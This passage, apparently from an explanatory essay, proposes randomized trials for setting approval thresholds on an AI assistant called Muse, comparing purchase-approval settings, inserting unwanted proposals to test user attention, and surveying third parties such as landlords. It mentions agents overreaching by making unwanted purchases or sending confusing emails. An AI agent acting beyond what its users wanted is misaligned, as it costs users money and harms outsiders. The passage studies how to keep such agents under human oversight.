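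Ordinary usage data are a poor basis for comparing settings, because users choose when to turn prompts off. A company could get better evidence by randomly assigning volunteers to different settings. For example, half might approve every purchase and the other half only purchases above $20. The company could then compare returns, disputes and time spent, and have people review a sample of purchases that nobody complained about. Low spending caps and guaranteed refunds would limit losses, and the company could end the trial early if the rate of overreach passed an agreed limit.

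Muse is popular enough that such a trial could be large. If the invented rates from the two-setting comparison held over 10,000 tasks per setting, the range for the threshold would narrow from $150–$4,000 to about $220–$400. With the volunteers' consent, the company could also measure their attention directly by occasionally inserting a harmless but clearly unwanted proposal and counting how many of them refuse it.

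These trials would still undercount harm to people outside them. A landlord who gets a confusing email from a tenant's assistant won't request a refund from Meta or OpenAI. To include that harm in H, the company would have to contact some of the people its agents write to and ask what happened.
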